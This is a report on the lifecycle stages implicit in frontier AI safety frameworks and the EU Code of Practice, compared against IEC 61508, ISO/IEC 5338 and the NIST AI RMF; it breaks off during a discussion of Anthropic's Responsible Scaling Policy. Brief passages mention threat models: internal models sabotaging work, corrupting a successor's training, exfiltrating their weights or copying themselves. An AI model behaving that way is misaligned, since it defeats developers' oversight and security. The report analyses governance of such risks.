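# Lifecycle stages assumed by frontier AI safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

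## Frontier safety frameworks, the EU Code and what a lifecycle is

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. The European Union's counterpart is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Both set duties for particular points in a model's life, such as testing the model when training reaches a certain size, getting approval before release, and reporting an incident after it happens.

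A lifecycle is the sequence of stages a product passes through, from first concept to retirement. Safety standards in older branches of engineering list these stages, but most AI frameworks do not. Readers can still infer the stages from the duties a framework sets out. For example, a duty that begins "before release" implies a release and a stage before it. The stages a policy assumes without listing them make up its implicit lifecycle.

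### How companies make and use a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into six stages. Developers first collect data, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. The second stage is pretraining, the first and largest training run, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text, images or sound by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

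Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A growing share of recent progress has come from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run, which matters for any rule that measures a model by the size of its first training run.

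In the remaining stages, the model becomes a product. Developers connect it to filters, tools and an interface, as OpenAI did in building ChatGPT around its GPT models. They deploy it internally, for their own staff, or externally, for customers and the public. They can release it externally through the company's servers or as open weights, which anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report*'s list ends with monitoring and updates, which follow deployment. A full lifecycle also needs a retirement stage, when the company stops making the model available and may delete the weights. Open-weight models largely can't be retired, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

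In practice, the stages overlap. Microsoft AI (2026), in its technical report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, describes data preparation, training, evaluation and safety testing as one continuous loop, with staff attacking the model to find weaknesses throughout development. The data stage can continue almost until release. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company placed that model on the EU market on 3 September 2026, and the latest training data dated from 6 August, four weeks earlier. Some of the data came from OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, so using those models was also part of developing the new one.

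Internal deployment also overlaps with training, and this overlap matters most for safety rules. Anthropic dated one case in the system card (the document a developer publishes on a model's properties and tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested very strong capabilities, so before letting staff at large use an early version, the company held, for the first time, a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage its internal systems. Staff got that version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April and gave outside access only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Since Anthropic calls the February model the "first early version" and ran most of the published tests on a final snapshot, training evidently continued while staff were using the model.

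Six weeks is not unusual. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the comparable period for GPT-4 at roughly six months. The period has probably been shorter for more recent models, though companies often do not disclose it.

Release is not a clear boundary either. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects the company's system cards, lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum for a Luna update of 29 October. Each policy has to define whether a model updated in this way counts as the same model, a modified one or a new one, and that classification determines which duties start again.

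### From voluntary policies to the EU Code

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to produce their own, and four more joined later. The signatories committed to assessing risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, which left them a good deal of discretion.

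METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The typical policy defines thresholds for a few dangerous capabilities. It commits the company to test its models against those thresholds and to add safeguards, or stop, when a model comes too close. The policies differ more on timing. METR found provisions on when or how often to evaluate in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

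Companies wrote their frontier safety frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them at will. Even so, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules.

In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act places documentation and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, which are those capable enough to fall under the strictest tier. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is vague about how they should do this. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to fill the gap, with input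 from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority.

The Code came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns severe risks, and it applies only to the few companies that provide models with systemic risk. Its two central documents are a framework covering the company's whole approach, much like the voluntary policies, and a Model Report for each model, which explains why that model's systemic risks are acceptable. The underlying duties in the Act applied from 2 August 2025. Enforcement is due to begin on 2 August 2026 for new models and on 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market.

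Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance by other means. CSET says that signatories gain a presumption of conformity with the law, but this is somewhat too strong, because the safety and security chapter states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

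The first recital of the same chapter sets out a "Principle of Appropriate Lifecycle Management" (European Commission, 2025). Providers are to assess and mitigate risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development before and after a model's placing on the market, the EU term for first making it available there. Placing on the market is the only specific point in the lifecycle that the recital identifies, so a reader has to find the others in the duties.

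### Why a duty depends on its date

The effectiveness of a safety duty depends on when it falls due. For example, a rule that a company must test a model before making it generally available would not have required testing of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to release generally, even though staff had been working with the model since February.

Delaney and colleagues describe the risks of such a period. Models inside a company often have access to its code, its training infrastructure and the systems that test other models. A misbehaving model, or an employee with bad intentions, could corrupt the training of a successor or copy the weights out of the company. Some internal versions also lack the safeguards that the public version will have. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that internal use affects later releases, because companies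 use their strongest models to speed up the research that produces the next ones.

Some duties may still belong later in the lifecycle. Post-training and better tools can make a model much more capable, so a test on a half-finished model may badly understate the risk of the finished one. A public launch also brings in outside testers and critics who never see a purely internal system. A company that wants to guard against harm during development and also assess the model people will use has to test at least twice. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use and, separately, the safeguards and monitoring for the public version.

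### Four questions

The method for recovering an implicit lifecycle consists of four questions about each text:

1. What makes an assessment due?
2. What may not proceed without approval?
3. What must the company repeat, and how often?
4. When does the duty end?

An invented clause shows how they work:

> Before we publicly release a new model, we will test it for dangerous capabilities, and our safety committee must approve the results. We will repeat the tests every six months while the model is publicly available.

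The first question is about trigger points, which are the events, dates or measured quantities that make an assessment due. Naver, the South Korean internet company, combines a date with a measured quantity. Its policy aims for an evaluation every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. The trigger point in the invented clause is an event, the planned public release, so the company could complete pretraining and let staff start using the model without making an assessment due. The word "before" also doesn't set an interval. The company could run its tests the evening before release, or three months earlier on a version that post-training then changed.

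The second question is about gates, which are points that nobody may pass until a stated condition is met. Here the only gate is before public release, so the company may keep training a model that has failed every test. It may also give the model to its engineers, and perhaps to a few chosen customers, since "public" might not include them.

This clause requires repeat tests at fixed intervals. These catch slow changes, such as users finding new ways to draw out a capability, but can miss fast ones. If the company ships a substantial update a month after release, the clause requires no new test for another five months, unless the updated version counts as "new", which the clause does not define.

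The duty ends when the public can no longer obtain the model. Staff may keep using it after then, and the weights may stay on the company's servers, where they are still worth stealing. If the company released the weights openly, the duty may never end, because copies remain available whatever the company does.

The answers give a short lifecycle: undivided development, testing, release, public operation in six-month cycles, and withdrawal. Because texts use different words for the stages, this report compares each result against the same list of eleven: concept and scope; hazard analysis and safety requirements; data; pretraining; post-training; validation; internal deployment; release; operation and monitoring; modification; and retirement. The invented clause attaches duties to validation, release and operation. It includes retirement only as the point where those duties end, and does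 not address the other seven stages.

How much a missing stage matters depends on whether a serious risk can arise or grow at that stage and whether another duty already covers that risk. The gap at modification would matter a good deal if updates regularly added capabilities, but much less if another clause required a test before every update.

### What the method cannot show

A company may act at a stage that its public text does not mention, and companies add steps as they go. Anthropic said it held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview because it was concerned about early training results, and it had never held such a review before. OpenAI described its check before internal use in a launch document for one model. A written duty also does not prove that anyone carried it out. Williams and Freund point out that even Anthropic's new public risk reports still rest largely on the company's account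 of itself.

Outsiders have little means of closing this gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from April 2026, finds that policymakers and the public still cannot see enough to measure the risks of internal use. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. The Code helps regulators more than the public. Signatories must submit their Model Reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, but CSET notes that they need to publish summaries only under limited conditions.

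Ambiguous wording is another limit. If the invented clause had said "before deployment" instead of "before the public release", its gate might have come weeks or months earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. A text's own definition settles which meaning applies, but without one, two lifecycles are possible.

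The texts also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* index lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them dated from February to May 2026. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced about two months later with a version that no longer implied a pause in development if safeguards fell short. A reconstruction is therefore valid only for its stated version and date.

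## The lifecycles set out in IEC 61508, ISO/IEC 5338 and the NIST AI RMF

Most of the eleven comparison stages come from three documents other than the AI policies, because a list drawn only from the policies could not show what all of them leave out. IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronic and software systems that keep dangerous machinery safe. ISO/IEC 5338 is a standard for building and running AI systems of any kind. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

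Of the three, only IEC 61508 sets out a full sequence of phases with requirements attached to each. ISO/IEC 5338 mainly describes activities and lets each organisation arrange them. NIST's framework has a short list of stages but sorts its recommendations into four groups of risk-management tasks that apply across those stages.

### The sixteen phases of IEC 61508

Before the 1980s, the logic that shut down a dangerous plant ran on electrical relays, which engineers could inspect and understand. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of teaching notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, they objected that software was harder to check, that its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and that people could change it too easily. The International Electrotechnical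 Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998, after industry had spent much of the decade looking for safe ways to use programmable controllers. The second edition followed in 2010, and process plants, carmakers and railways now have their own related standards.

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor that may overheat. Using a sensor to cut the power is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but isn't functional safety, because it doesn't respond to an input. In the standard's terms, the motor is the "equipment under control" and cutting the power is a safety function.

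The phase names below come from IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The numbers come from *Functional Safety*, a wall chart by SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden. "E/E/PE" stands for electrical, electronic or programmable electronic.

| Phase | What it hands on |
|---|---|
| 1. Concept | An understanding of the equipment, its control system and its surroundings |
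| 2. Overall scope definition | The boundary of the hazard analysis |
| 3. Hazard and risk analysis | The hazardous events, their causes, and their risks or consequences |
| 4. Overall safety requirements | A safety function for each hazardous event, and the risk reduction it must provide |
| 5. Overall safety requirements allocation | A division of those requirements among particular systems and measures |
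| 6. Overall operation and maintenance planning | A plan for phase 14 |
| 7. Overall safety validation planning | A plan for phase 13 |
| 8. Overall installation and commissioning planning | A plan for phase 12 |
| 9. E/E/PE system safety requirements specification | A specification for the designers |
| 10. E/E/PE safety-related systems: realisation | Finished hardware and software |
| 11. Other risk reduction measures: specification and realisation | Non-electronic protection, such as relief valves |
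| 12. Overall installation and commissioning | Installed systems, ready for validation |
| 13. Overall safety validation | Evidence that the installed systems meet the requirements |
| 14. Overall operation, maintenance and repair | Failure records and requests for changes |
| 15. Overall modification and retrofit | An approved change, and a return to an earlier phase |
| 16. Decommissioning or disposal | Nothing further; the lifecycle ends |

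### A pressure vessel from concept to disposal

Lundteigen's running example is a vessel on a process plant that separates gas from liquid. The mixture flowing into it could explode if it escaped into the air. In the first two phases, engineers describe the vessel and the controller that regulates its liquid level, and they set the boundary of the analysis. They leave out the protective devices for now because they want to know how dangerous the vessel would be without them. The boundary needs some care because a study of a ship's propeller without its engine, for example, would miss hazards that arise between the two.

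For the hazard and risk analysis, people who know the plant's design, operation and maintenance hold a workshop to review the vessel. They take each property, such as flow, pressure or level, and consider what would happen with more of it, less of it or none. They find the main hazard when they consider more pressure. If the outlet valve closes when it shouldn't, pressure builds up and the vessel may explode. The engineers assume that the valve will close this way about once a year.

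Phase 4 then sets the overall safety requirement. The vessel needs protection that cuts the risk of overpressure by a factor of 1,000, from one expected event a year to one every 1,000 years. The requirement doesn't specify a device yet. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, shows why with the example of a busy road. A requirement to keep pedestrians and moving traffic apart could be met with a signalled crossing, a footbridge or a bypass. If engineers started by specifying traffic lights, they would rule out the footbridge and the bypass before comparing the options.

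In phase 5 the engineers divide the work between two devices. An automatic shut-off, which closes the inlet valve when the pressure gets too high, must cut the risk by a factor of 100. A mechanical relief valve, which releases gas to a flare, provides the remaining factor of 10:

1 per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 per 1,000 years

The shut-off must therefore fail no more than once in 100 times the plant needs it. The multiplication is valid only if the two devices fail independently. If a single fault could disable both, the vessel would be far more dangerous than calculated.

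Engineers express the reliability required of the shut-off as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For protection that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and SIL 2 covers those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The shut-off falls exactly on the border between the two, so Lundteigen chooses the stricter level, SIL 2. The relief valve gets no level because it is purely mechanical.

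In phases 6 to 8, the engineers plan how operators will test and repair the shut-off, how the team will show that it works, and how to install it. In phase 9 they write the detailed specification, which can be precise. In an example from *SIL Methodology*, a brochure from the engineering company ABB, a valve on a different pressure tank must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. According to the IEC guide, the requirements must be complete before anyone designs the safety system.

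The shut-off consists of a pressure sensor, a controller and the inlet valve. Its SIL affects how much spare hardware it needs, how the programmers work and which tools they may use. Other engineers supply the relief valve in phase 11, which the standard includes in the lifecycle but doesn't regulate in detail. After installation, the team validates the whole arrangement on site, because a sensor that passed every factory test may still give a wrong reading if someone mounted it in the wrong place.

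Operation can last 10 to 30 years. Staff test the shut-off, record its failures and use the records to recalculate how likely it is to fail. If the result is worse than SIL 2 allows, they can test it more often. This limits how long a fault can stay hidden but does not make the equipment more reliable, so they may also have to replace parts. While the shut-off is out of service for repair, another measure has to protect the vessel. At the end of the vessel's life, the owner has to plan the order of removal and can't simply remove the shut-off first, because the vessel stays dangerous until it is empty.

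### How a modification sends work back

An arrow on the Swedish chart leads from phase 15 "back to appropriate overall safety lifecycle phase". Lundteigen warns that replacing the vessel's pressure sensor with one that has a different measuring range may require a revision of the original hazard and risk assessment, even though it looks like routine maintenance. The same applies to changing the pressure at which the shut-off acts.

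ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* describes the usual procedure for changing a safety instrumented system (SIS), the kind of system to which the shut-off belongs. A competent person or team first assesses the proposed change in a written report, and someone equally competent but independent reviews it. If the change could affect safety, work returns to the earliest phase it affects and proceeds from there.

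The rework can be considerable. Lundteigen gives an example from the design stage, where a fuller analysis of the vessel includes more of the ways the pressure could rise. The expected interval between accidents is 833 years, but the requirement is 10,000. The engineers add a second automatic function, which opens valves to the flare and is allowed to fail once in every 20 demands. This multiplies the interval by 20, to about 16,700 years, but the new function needs its own specification, installation and tests.

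Under IEC 61508, the amount of rework depends on what a change affects, not on whether the owner calls the result a new vessel or the old one with a new part. The AI policies often rely on that kind of label.

### How far IEC 61508 fits AI

Fowler argues that parts of the rail and air-traffic sectors have misunderstood the early phases. Engineers there concentrated on how often safety systems fail and paid too little attention to how much risk they remove when they work. Fowler puts the relationship as an equation:

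δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

Here δR(act) is the risk reduction that a safety system actually provides, and δR(max) is the reduction it would provide if it never failed. δR(l) is the reduction lost when the system fails to act, and δR(c) is the new risk it creates by acting wrongly. At a signalled crossing, a dark signal would count towards δR(l), and a green light shown to cars and pedestrians at once would count towards δR(c). Even a signal that never failed would not protect a pedestrian who ignored it, so δR(max) is always less than the whole risk.

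The same distinction applies to an AI safeguard. If a company published only how often its misuse filter malfunctions, readers could not work out how much risk the filter removes. They would also need to know what the model could do without the filter and which kinds of misuse the filter would miss even when working as designed.

On Lundteigen's reading, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit the use of AI. The standard calls for correct specifications, freedom from built-in design faults, understandable software and predictable behaviour. But an AI system's specification is largely implicit in its training data, and engineers can't review a trained model the way they review ordinary code.

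This objection is about AI that carries out a safety function, such as a model that decides when to close the inlet valve. A frontier model is more like the vessel, because it is the source of the danger and the safety functions are the filters, monitors and access controls around it. IEC notes that the overall lifecycle can also serve as a framework for safety systems based on other technologies, so it is reasonable to compare AI policies with that lifecycle. It would be much harder to claim that an AI company complies with it, partly because many of the filters and monitors are also AI models.

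The IEC 61508 lifecycle also covers deliberate harm, which is a large part of what AI companies worry about. The standard requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, for all relevant phases, but leaves security measures to other standards. For an AI model, the hazard analysis would include theft of the weights, but separate rules would cover how to protect the servers.

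The certification firm exida's *Back to Basics 07* explains that companies can use any safety lifecycle and that the sixteen steps in IEC 61508 are nominal. The related standard for process plants, IEC 61511, has twelve, according to Automation World's *Safety*. To conform to IEC 61508, a company must still show that it has met all the relevant requirements and the objectives of each clause, including the one on decommissioning. The standard also sets minimum levels of independence for the people who assess functional safety, and these apply in every phase except phase 11.

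### ISO/IEC 5338 and the stages of ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 5338, published in December 2023, is mainly about processes. A process, such as risk management, is a set of activities with a purpose and an outcome, and it may continue throughout an AI system's life. A stage, such as deployment, is a part of that life during which several processes may be under way.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) lists 33 processes, from acquiring products and data to disposing of the finished system. Thirty of them come from two general engineering standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems and ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software. The drafters took some over unchanged and adapted others to AI. They also added three new ones:

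- Knowledge acquisition means finding, collecting and refining knowledge and putting it into a form that a system can use. It matters most for systems built on hand-written rules, but developers of machine-learning models also need it to choose suitable data.
- AI data engineering covers acquiring, labelling, preparing and updating the data.
- Continuous validation means testing the model after deployment. It can detect data drift, where real inputs have moved away from what the model learned from, and concept drift, where the desired output has changed.

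Developers of a machine-learning model first set requirements, then acquire and prepare the data, train and tune the model, test it, deploy it, and test it again in use. Pretraining and post-training both fall under "train and tune". That is adequate for fraud detection or predictive maintenance, where a company may train one model for one job. For a frontier model, that single step covers months of work and several changes in capability.

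The stages come from ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a standard that defines AI terms and concepts. Its example lifecycle has eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Verification checks that a piece of work matches its specification, and validation checks that the system does its job in its real setting.

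ISO/IEC 5338 differs from this list in one stage, continuous validation. ISO/IEC 22989 applies that stage to systems that keep learning in use, and ISO/IEC 5338 extends it to systems that don't, because the conditions around a model can change even when its weights stay the same. This is important for frontier models because users can find new ways to draw out a capability long after training has finished.

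ISO/IEC prescribes no specific lifecycle and offers these stages only as an example. Stages can overlap, and a team can return to an earlier one, such as going back to design after a failed test. During re-evaluation, developers may repeat development and deployment several times to fix bugs or update the system. According to a note, stages can have entry and exit criteria, which would work as gates, but these depend on the requirements of the particular system.

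The two standards also differ on when requirements should be final. Under IEC 61508, engineers complete the safety requirements before they design the safety system. ISO/IEC 5338 assumes that AI developers may specify a few requirements, demonstrate a prototype, refine the requirements and discover further gaps once people use the system. This is much closer to how AI companies work, and it may be the only practical approach when nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do. But a team that writes its safety requirements after seeing the prototype can choose ones that the prototype already meets.

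ISO/IEC 5338 is stricter about omissions. An organisation that claims conformity must carry out every process, or justify and document the absence of any that is irrelevant to its system. A company with no plans for disposal would have to explain why. Different organisations may also be responsible for different stages, as when one supplies the data or the model and another deploys the finished system. This is common for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products.

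### The NIST AI RMF

Version 1.0 of the NIST AI RMF, published in January 2023, lists six stages in developing and running a system: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use model, verify and validate, deploy and use, and operate and monitor. A seventh heading, "use or impacted by", covers the people who use the system or are affected by it.

NIST adapted this lifecycle from work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which published a framework in 2022 for classifying AI systems by their context, data, model, tasks, and effects on people and the planet. NIST matched these dimensions to the lifecycle's stages. For example, the data and input dimension belongs to the stage of collecting and processing data. NIST also gave testing more prominence and recommends it throughout the lifecycle, not only at the testing stage.

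The recommendations fall under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, and it underlies the other three. Mapping establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. Measuring covers tests and other ways of tracking the risks. Managing means deciding what to do about the risks and doing it.

An organisation can return to each function at several stages. For example, while planning a model, a developer could map the risk that it will help someone carry out a cyberattack. The developer could then measure that risk on an early version and again before deployment, and manage it by restricting access. If users found a way around the restrictions during operation, the developer would have to measure and manage the risk again. NIST warns that measurements taken early in the lifecycle may differ from later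 ones, and that some risks are latent at first and grow as a system changes. These are good reasons to repeat an assessment, though NIST sets no interval for doing so.

The NIST AI RMF has decision points similar to gates. The map function should give an organisation enough information for an initial decision on whether to go ahead at all. Under the manage function, it decides whether development or deployment should proceed. IEC 61508 places such decisions in a sequence of phases, while NIST leaves their timing and the conditions for passing them to the organisation.

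NIST includes decommissioning among its tasks, but not as a lifecycle stage. Under the govern function, organisations should have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. Under the manage function, they should be able to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and their plans for monitoring after deployment should include decommissioning. This resembles the OECD's 2019 account of the AI lifecycle, which ended with operation and monitoring and treated retirement as a decision that could be made at any time during that phase.

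The NIST framework addresses the end of a system's life, but its stages do not include it. The four questions used to recover an implicit lifecycle therefore apply to whole texts, not just to their diagrams or headings.

### Current versions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still current in July 2026, when Lundteigen last revised the notes. By then, IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published a technical report on using AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), and Lundteigen says work to turn it into a formal standard was in progress. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is about functional safety for systems that contain AI, so it could eventually ease the mismatch over AI-based safeguards.

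In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing them would not affect the lifecycle stages. The comparison uses the 2010 version of IEC 61508, the 2022 version of ISO/IEC 22989, and the 2023 versions of ISO/IEC 5338 and the AI RMF.

### Deriving the eleven comparison stages

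Eight of the eleven stages come from the published lifecycles, although not every document includes all eight. The other three (pretraining, post-training and internal deployment) are additions for frontier AI.

| Comparison stage | IEC 61508 | ISO/IEC 22989 and 5338 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and scope | Phases 1–2 | Inception | Plan and design |
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Phases 3–5 and 9 | Inception; risk management and requirements processes | Plan and design; map function |
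| Data | No separate phase | AI data engineering process | Collect and process data |
| Pretraining (added) | Within phase 10 | Within design and development | Within build and use model |
| Post-training (added) | Within phase 10 | Within design and development | Within build and use model |
| Validation | Phase 13 | Verification and validation | Verify and validate |
| Internal deployment (added) | No separate phase | No separate stage | No separate stage |
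| Release | Phase 12 | Deployment | Deploy and use |
| Operation and monitoring | Phase 14 | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation | Operate and monitor |
| Modification | Phase 15 | Re-evaluation; maintenance process | No stage; tasks under manage |
| Retirement | Phase 16 | Retirement; disposal process | No stage; tasks under govern and manage |

The first two stages draw most on IEC 61508. The AI documents also begin with planning, but they less clearly separate the description of a system from the analysis of its hazards. The separation is useful because a company can describe a planned model in detail without considering how it might cause harm. The table groups specification (phase 9) with hazard analysis because both determine what the safeguards must achieve before anyone builds them.

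The AI documents, ISO/IEC 5338 and the NIST AI RMF, add work on data to the lifecycle. In IEC 61508, engineers determine what a safety system does by specifying and programming it, so the overall lifecycle needs no separate data phase. IEC's table of contents for the software part of the standard lists an annex on adapting lifecycles to data-driven systems, but the annex is only informative.

Some of the sixteen phases have no row of their own. The three planning phases each prepare for a later phase, so a duty to plan for monitoring counts under operation and monitoring. Phase 11 covers other risk reduction measures. The nearest equivalents for an AI model include physical security and staff vetting, which may apply at any point, so each such duty counts under the stage at which the policy requires it.

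IEC 61508 puts validation after installation because engineers need to test the vessel's shut-off in the plant where it will work. A general-purpose model isn't used in a single setting, and its developer can test it before release but can't reproduce everything that millions of users will do with it. The comparison therefore follows the AI documents in putting validation before release, and it counts tests on the model in use as part of operation and monitoring.

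The comparison needs separate stages for pretraining and post-training because policies can attach duties to either. With a single training stage, a policy that covered only one of the two would appear to cover both.

Internal deployment is the largest departure from the published lifecycles, because a developer's staff can start using a model before its safeguards have been validated. IEC 61508 places validation before operation, whoever the operators are. ISO/IEC 5338 and the NIST AI RMF include a deployment stage, but they don't distinguish between use by the developer's staff and use by the public. With frontier models, the two can begin weeks or months apart, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview.

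The order of the eleven stages is therefore approximate. For example, internal deployment is listed after validation but may begin earlier in practice. A policy gets credit for a stage if it imposes a duty at that stage, even if the company reaches the stages in a different order.

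## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023. Its early versions required new safety tests whenever a model had grown by a set amount, and prohibited further training or use until the right safeguards were ready. Since February 2026, the policy has mainly required Anthropic to publish a report on its models every three to six months. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still the latest in early December.

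### Testing by growth and by date

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. It showed early signs of dangerous abilities but wasn't reliable enough to be much help to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

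The policy required a test after each fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute estimates how much computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. For example, doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the training methods increases effective compute fourfold.

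Anthropic also planned a safety margin. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, and the tests give a warning at 1 unit or more. A model at 0.99 units passes. The next test comes at 3.96 units at the latest, when the model triggers the warning but is still well below 6 units.

This worked only if the margin really was sixfold. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy updates that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Version 2.0, from October 2024, dropped the sixfold margin and extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

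Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split testing into two steps. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. A model met this standard if effective compute had risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Full testing then had to follow, ideally within about a month. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure how much those improvements added. Calendar time became the basis of the whole policy much later.

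### Gates on training, storage and use

From version 2.0 onwards, the ASLs described sets of safeguards instead of models, and capability thresholds determined when a model needed the next set. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for AI research. The lower research threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The upper one was an acceleration that would fit two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period:

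4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

Two years' growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. A model that required the full ASL-3 safeguards could not go into use without them, even among Anthropic's own staff, although for internal use access controls and monitoring could replace the most intensive testing. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model, and if it could not secure the weights, it had to delete them.

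If a model in pretraining became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic had to pause the run until that security was in place. Safeguards against misuse were not required until deployment.

The exceptions to these gates grew over time. In version 1.0, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, but rejected other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 2.1 had also dropped the promise to define the tests for each new level in advance.

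### The February 2026 rewrite

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding its thresholds hard to apply. According to its update log, the company determined on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold. But the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out, and the assessment was more subjective than the company would have liked. Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work it was used for. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made risk reports central to the policy.

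Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe once they reach certain thresholds, but it does not promise to do this if other developers do not. Its own main commitments are to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements and to publish Risk Reports.

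### Risk Reports in version 3.4

The four questions for recovering an implicit lifecycle have quite different answers before and after the rewrite:

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
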